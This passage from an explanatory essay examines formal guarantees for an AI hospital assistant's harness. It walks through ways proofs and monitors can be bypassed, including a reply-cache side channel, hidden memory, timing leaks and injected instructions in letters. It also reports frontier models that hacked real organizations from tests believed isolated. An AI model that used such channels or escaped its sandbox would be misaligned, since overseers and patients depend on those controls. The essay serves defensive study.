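For the consent rule itself, the hospital has no reason to settle for a bound, because a monitor can check the register every time. A bound is useful for the part that the monitor can't decide, such as whether an email that a classifier has passed as harmless reveals a diagnosis after all. The hospital could draw 3,000 of these emails at random and have clinicians read them. If they found no diagnosis, the hospital could claim:

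> With 95% confidence, at most 0.1% of the emails this classifier passes reveal a diagnosis in the clinicians' judgment, as long as the model, its settings and the mix of requests stay as they were in March.

Each part of the sentence is necessary. The rate is per email, so a patient faces a risk higher than 0.1% if the assistant writes 50 emails about them. "In the clinicians' judgment" tells readers that clinicians did the checking, and the statistics can't reveal their mistakes. The final condition excludes new models, new kinds of requests and attackers. If insurers can write to the assistant, the hospital should say explicitly that attackers are excluded.

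The bound permits some disclosures, so the hospital can't shorten it to "the assistant does not reveal diagnoses without consent". Because a disclosure can't be undone, somebody has to decide, before the assistant goes into use, how many are acceptable.

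## Where the proof and the running system come apart

Proofs, like statistical bounds, hold only under certain conditions. These conditions connect the formal model to the running system, so a proof checker, which works only on the formal model, can't test them. For the hospital assistant, the main conditions concern the language model's replies, the labels on the data, the routes by which an email can leave, and everything the harness depends on, from the compiler to the processor.

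### When replies are not independent

The theorem for LLMbda, Garby and colleagues' language, applies to its running interpreter if the model's replies are independent draws from fixed distributions. This means that only the text of the current conversation may affect the probabilities of the next reply. A company that serves a model to many customers could break this condition without changing anything the hospital can see.

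Hidden memory would do the most damage. Suppose the company adds a feature that carries facts between a customer's conversations. The assistant reads a patient's record in a forked conversation, which LLMbda then discards. It then asks the model, in a clean conversation, to write a routine acknowledgment to the insurer. LLMbda labels the acknowledgment public because nothing secret has entered that conversation. But the memory feature has carried over the diagnosis, so the model may mention it even though every label check passes.

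A cache of stored replies could leak the diagnosis less directly. Suppose the service keeps only its latest reply and returns it again if the same prompt comes next. The assistant runs this program and sends both numbers to the insurer:

1. In a clean conversation, ask the model for a random number from 1 to 100.
2. In a separate conversation that holds the patient's record, ask the model a question only if the patient has diabetes.
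3. In another clean conversation, repeat the request for a random number.

If the model picks evenly among the 100 numbers, the two numbers match with these probabilities:

| | Patient with diabetes | Any other patient |
|---|---|---|
| Independent replies | 1% | 1% |
| Service with the one-reply cache | 1% | 100% |

The question in step 2 pushes the first number out of the cache. An insurer who receives two different numbers therefore knows that the patient has diabetes, although each number on its own is random.

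Updating the model is less of a problem. The theorem holds for any fixed distributions, so it still applies if the company replaces the model between runs. An update during a run matters only if the secret affects which requests come before the update. For example, if the assistant takes longer over patients with diabetes, their letters might come from the new version and everyone else's from the old one.

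Rounding can also make replies depend on unrelated requests. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the result. With three significant digits:

```
(1000 + 4) + 4   →   1000 + 4   →   1000
1000 + (4 + 4)   →   1000 + 8   →   1010
```

A server that batches several customers' requests may add numbers in a different order when the batch size changes, so the same prompt can produce slightly different probabilities. Any leak through this effect would probably be tiny, but the theorem does not cover it.

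The hospital can test for all of these by sending one prompt thousands of times and looking for repeated replies or a gradual drift, or by putting an invented secret into one conversation and searching for it in others. Such tests can disprove independence but can't prove it. A better safeguard is to run a fixed copy of the model on the hospital's own machines, with no memory or reply cache, and to process secret and public conversations on separate copies. Garby and colleagues give the model's name (GPT-5.2) and temperature (1.0) with their example runs. That helps others repeat the runs, but the name doesn't show what the provider is running.

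The arbitrary-oracle assumption avoids the problem entirely. Moon and Varshney let the model choose each action by any function of the history so far, and they treat a model that makes random choices as one fixed sequence of choices at a time. A cache, a hidden memory or a hostile provider therefore can't invalidate their theorem. Under the same assumption, however, an email the monitor permits could contain anything.

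A proof of noninterference can't simply adopt the same assumption, because a model that may do anything could retain a secret from one conversation and output it in the next. To rule that out, the harness would have to withhold from the insurer everything the model writes after reading a secret, including text from conversations that don't appear to contain one.

### Authentic labels and correct labels

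A proof about information flow takes the starting labels as given. Cryptography can protect them from forgery. Rajagopalan and Rao (2026), in *Protecting Context and Prompts*, describe such a scheme, built on a platform from Rajagopalan's company, MACAW Security. Each prompt becomes a signed record:

```
P  =  ( text, id, parent, policy, σ )
```

The parent is the earlier prompt from which the agent derived this one, and σ is a digital signature over all the other parts. If someone without the private key alters a part, the signature becomes invalid.

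The policy lists what the prompt may access, what it may not, and further limits such as "read only". When an agent derives a new prompt, the system combines the parent's policy with those of the tool and the organization:

- The new prompt may access only what all the policies allow.
- It may not access anything that one of them denies.
- The strictest limits apply.

Permissions therefore cannot grow from one prompt to the next, and Rajagopalan and Rao prove by induction that no chain of prompts can restore access that the original request denied. If a clinician's request excludes patient records, no tool call derived from that request can open one, however an attacker words the instructions.

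They protect the agent's stored history with a chain of fingerprints:

```
Hₙ₊₁  =  SHA-256( Hₙ, signature of the request, result )
```

SHA-256 is a standard function that turns any data into a short fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same fingerprint. Changing an old result changes every fingerprint after it. But as printed, the signature covers the request and not its result. An attacker who could rewrite the entire history could replace a result and recompute the later fingerprints, so the hospital would need to keep a copy of the latest fingerprint somewhere the attacker can't reach.

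Rajagopalan and Rao report that their defenses detected every attack in a test set from six categories, with no false alarms. They also write that breaking the guarantees requires breaking the cryptography. That may be true of forgery, as long as nobody steals a key, but a label can be authentic and wrong:

| What the hospital can verify | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|
| The insurer sent this letter. | The letter claims falsely that the patient has consented. |
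| A clerk labeled this file "routine". | The file contains a diagnosis. |
| The redaction program finished. | It missed a name. |
| The hospital's agent derived this prompt from the clinician's request. | A hidden instruction in a letter led the agent to write it. |

In the last case the agent signs the prompt with its own key, so the signature is valid. The inherited policy still limits the damage. Rajagopalan and Rao suggest using a language model to score how far each prompt has drifted from the original request, in order to catch the change of purpose. Their theorems don't cover that score.

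If a diagnosis is mislabeled as public, the assistant can send it to anyone without violating a noninterference theorem. Such errors can be found only by checking the records against the facts. Staff can compare entries in the consent register with the signed forms, and an auditor can inspect a random sample of file labels. If the auditor checks 300 labels and finds no mistakes, the hospital can state with 95% confidence that at most about 1% of the labels are wrong.

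### Routes around the monitor

Correct labels don't help if an email can leave by a route where nothing checks them. Proofs about a harness therefore assume that no such route exists, an assumption Moon and Varshney call effect exclusivity. In 2026, AI developers reported that agents had reached real systems from tests the developers believed to be isolated. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* mentions a series of cases in which frontier models hacked organizations, including governments, during testing.

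These cases show that a developer's confidence in a system's isolation is weak evidence that the system is isolated, though they don't refute any theorem about a harness. Moon and Varshney give an older kind of example, a flaw called Copy Fail that was in the Linux kernel for nearly a decade and let a process gain privileges it should not have had. A verified harness running on that kernel could have been bypassed even though its proof was correct. Moon and Varshney therefore describe the sandbox, the kernel and the hardware as "operationally audited", while they verify the harness.

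The hospital can look for missed routes by recording all outgoing traffic on a separate machine and comparing it with the harness's list of events. One email in the traffic log without a matching event disproves effect exclusivity. A perfect match shows only that the assistant hasn't used another route so far. It is safer to close routes in advance, for example by letting the assistant's computer connect only to the mail server and the records system.

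### Everything beneath the harness

The seL4 microkernel is a useful comparison because its developers publish what their proofs assume. In *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 thesis of a British research program, Ammann describes HACMS, a project of the US defense research agency DARPA. In that project, verified components such as seL4 withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. These attacks tested the code and also the proofs' assumptions, which the proofs themselves can't check.

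A verified agent harness relies on more than seL4 does. Even after Dafny accepts Moon and Varshney's proofs, the guarantee depends on Dafny's verifier and compiler, on the code that passes the model's actions to the harness, and on the Python runtime and operating system below. The layers can fail in different ways:

| Layer | How it can fail | How the hospital can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler | The generated program behaves differently from the verified one. | Run both on many random inputs and compare the results, as Cedar's developers do. |
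| Parser for the model's output | It executes part of the text as code. | Review it for any function that runs text, and feed it malformed replies. |
| Operating system | A flaw lets the harness's process bypass its restrictions. | Install repairs promptly, hire testers to attack it, or use a verified kernel. |
| Clock | The time a reply takes reveals a secret. | Time the same task with different secrets. |
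| Hardware | A defect or stray electrical charge changes a stored value. | Use memory that detects errors, and inspect the machine. |

Replacing Linux with seL4 would strengthen only the operating-system row. The mail server would still be ordinary software.

Most of the theorems leave out timing, so it is easy to overlook. Suppose the assistant sends every insurer the same sentence, "Under review", but takes five seconds for patients with diabetes and two for everyone else because their records are longer. The text satisfies noninterference, but the delay reveals the diagnosis. The hospital can close this channel by sending all replies at a fixed hour, if the assistant always finishes by then.

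Ammann also notes that proof effort has historically grown too fast as systems get larger. seL4's developers could spread that effort over many years because a kernel's job changes slowly. A hospital's consent rules, tools and mail system change more often, and each change can invalidate one of the proof's assumptions even if the old proof still passes.

### A proof that includes the world

So far the outside world has appeared in the proofs only as a list of events, such as an email leaving the hospital. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want guarantees about what happens next. The 17 authors, who include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, call a system "guaranteed safe" if it comes with a quantitative guarantee built from three components:

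- The *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, including what is uncertain.
- The *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable.
- The *verifier* produces evidence that the system meets the specification in the world model, in a form that others can audit.

"Safety" here means any important requirement on the system, which is broader than a safety property of traces. The guarantee can be a proof for all inputs, an upper bound on the probability of a violation, or an estimate of such a bound that becomes accurate as the computation continues. If W is a set of world models and S the specification, a bound has the form:

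```
for every w in W:    P_w( the system violates S )   ≤   ε
```

The proof about the hospital's consent rule is a small example with ε = 0. Its world model contains the consent register and the act of sending an email, its specification is the consent policy, and its verifier is Dafny.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone can't provide enough assurance. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, and users got around its precautions within a day of its release. Test results also depend on conditions staying the same. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without needing help, Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that it probably fails less than once per million miles, but other drivers may become more aggressive once they are used to such cars. Even if conditions don't change, a million miles without a failure supports that rate with only about 63% confidence. At 95% confidence,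 the upper limit is about three failures per million miles.

A guarantee relative to W is useful only if the real world behaves like some member of W. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore require the world model to include every future effect that matters to the specification. Where feasible, the model should also allow more behaviors than can really happen, which they call conservative over-approximation.

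For the hospital, W could let an insurance clerk do anything with a letter, so nobody would have to understand how clerks behave. This doesn't make it harder to prove "No letter contains a diagnosis without consent", because that specification doesn't depend on what the clerk does. But "No patient loses insurance cover because of our letters" can't be proved with this W, because it allows a clerk to cancel a policy over a change of address. A narrower W, based on a prediction of what clerks do, might make the proof possible, but someone would have to defend the prediction.

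### Objections about physics, biology and people

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson doubts that anyone can defend such predictions for the dangers that matter most. His basic objection is that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and the physical world is not one. He gives the example of the Perseverance Mars rover, whose engineers used a verification tool to rule out certain internal faults in the landing software. They proved nothing about the landing itself, or about what the software would do if a transistor failed. Dickson says that about half of Mars missions have failed and that software accounts for about a fifth of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from 50% to about 40%.

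His other objections concern what a world model would need:

- *Detail.* Dalrymple and colleagues hope to bound the risk that a DNA sequence has harmful uses. Dickson argues that predicting what a new virus does to a person would require simulating the whole body for years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, specially simplified cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells.
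- *Data.* A simulation needs a starting state. When researchers at Google mapped about a millionth of a human brain, they produced 1.4 petabytes of data.
- *Help from AI.* Better AI will make proofs easier to find, but Dickson sees little evidence that it will supply the missing models and measurements soon enough.
- *Identity.* A customer who receives a proof about a machine can't easily tell whether it describes the machine in front of him.

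*Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk by Zac Hatfield-Dodds, makes the same point about biology. Hatfield-Dodds calls the models that such proofs need "a thousand years of progress in microbiology", and says scientists don't know what roughly 40% of human RNA does. He favors using AI to write verified software, but not as a substitute for other AI safety work. He thinks developers who did only this instead of building generally capable AI would lose to their competitors.

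The identity objection applies to the hospital. If the hospital installs a verified harness from a vendor, it can compute the program's fingerprint and compare it with the one in the proof's documentation. If the harness runs on the vendor's servers, the hospital receives only its replies, which an unverified program could also produce. Dickson concludes that any guarantee about a deployed system needs continuous physical inspection, including access to its hardware and source code, and he doubts that leading AI companies would agree to this.

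### What the proposals actually claim

In a reply on the same page as Dickson's essay, a reader calls his account of the proposals uncharitable. The reader says Dickson attacks a demand to prove that arbitrary DNA is harmless, although the proposals include narrower goals, such as synthesizers that provably can't make certain pathogens, machines that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, and AI chips that work only in a permitted place or for a limited time.

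The reply is persuasive for goals of this kind. Whether an ordered sequence matches a fixed list of pathogens is a question about text, so a program can answer it exactly without simulating anybody. The check resembles a monitor that compares an address with a list of insurers, and it has similar limits. It misses dangerous sequences that aren't on the list, and it depends on the machine having no other way to make DNA. Dickson's objection is much stronger against a promise that the machine will never produce anything harmful. Similarly, no monitor for the hospital's emails can guarantee that no patient will come to harm.

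Dickson also argues that proofs about drones or DNA synthesizers would be so valuable that we should already see some if they were practical. Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 proposal, attributes their absence to the effort proofs require, which she expects AI to reduce. Recent work gives her some support, since language models wrote most of the PocketFlow proofs and all of the proofs for Tether's policy. But Dickson had already granted that AI would help with theorem proving, and the PocketFlow and Tether proofs concern software, so neither project needed a model of a human body or mind.

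The two sides agree more about identity than the tone of the debate suggests. Ammann writes that someone who did not produce a proof needs "good reason to trust that the proof actually pertains to the system in question". In her thesis, she treats this as an open research problem and lists possible tools, including proofs that reveal nothing about the private data behind them and processors that can protect a computation from the machine's owner.

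### The Safeguarded AI program

The largest attempt described here to put these ideas into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million program that the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) began in 2024 under David Dalrymple. According to Ammann's thesis, the original aim was to show that advanced AI could do useful work in critical industries under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should reach users only through a "gatekeeper", a system that checks the AI's proposals against a world model and a specification.

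ARIA has since changed course twice. In November 2025 it canceled an £18 million plan to fund a dedicated machine learning organization, and it moved the money into tools for writing and checking formal models. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that every leading model of the previous year had exceeded his expectations, and that he now expected many of the abilities the program needed to arrive without its help.

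The second change came in 2026, when ARIA dropped a planned round of funding for physical applications and turned to cybersecurity. On its *Safeguarded AI* program page, the agency explains that progress in AI had disproved a hypothesis behind the original plan, that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. Ammann, who has replaced Dalrymple as director, with Dalrymple staying on as an adviser, adds that countries have become less likely to agree on gatekeepers in time to matter.

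Cybersecurity suits formal methods better than biology does, because engineers wrote the systems and can describe them exactly. Dalrymple's leading idea in 2025 was a verified firewall for the internet connections that control power grids and water systems. In a later version of its *Safeguarded AI* page, ARIA invites teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs "under clearly stated threat models and assumptions". The teams work in eight-week cycles, and a separate partner attacks each finished system to test the assumptions that the proofs leave unproved.

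ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress and has not reported that modeling the physical world failed. The change still looks like a concession to the critics, since Dickson recommended expecting verified code, not verified outcomes. But ARIA continues to fund work on modeling the physical world. Its *Funded projects* lists an active project at Oxford on certifying AI agents "in the world", led by Alessandro Abate, another co-author of the 2024 proposal. A team working on drug supply chains interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built mathematical models of their processes. Neither project has yet shown that a guarantee about such a model holds for the real system. The program ends in late 2027.

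Ammann expects that as AI takes over the proving, trust will rest mainly on the specifications and the assumptions around them, "exactly the artifacts humans need to understand and audit carefully". Part of the program develops tools to show people edge cases and hidden assumptions before they approve a specification. Another planned tool compares incoming observations with the world model while the system runs. In the hospital, it might detect that insurers had started writing from addresses missing from the harness's table. The proof about the consent rule would still pass, but the assistant would not be treating them as insurers.
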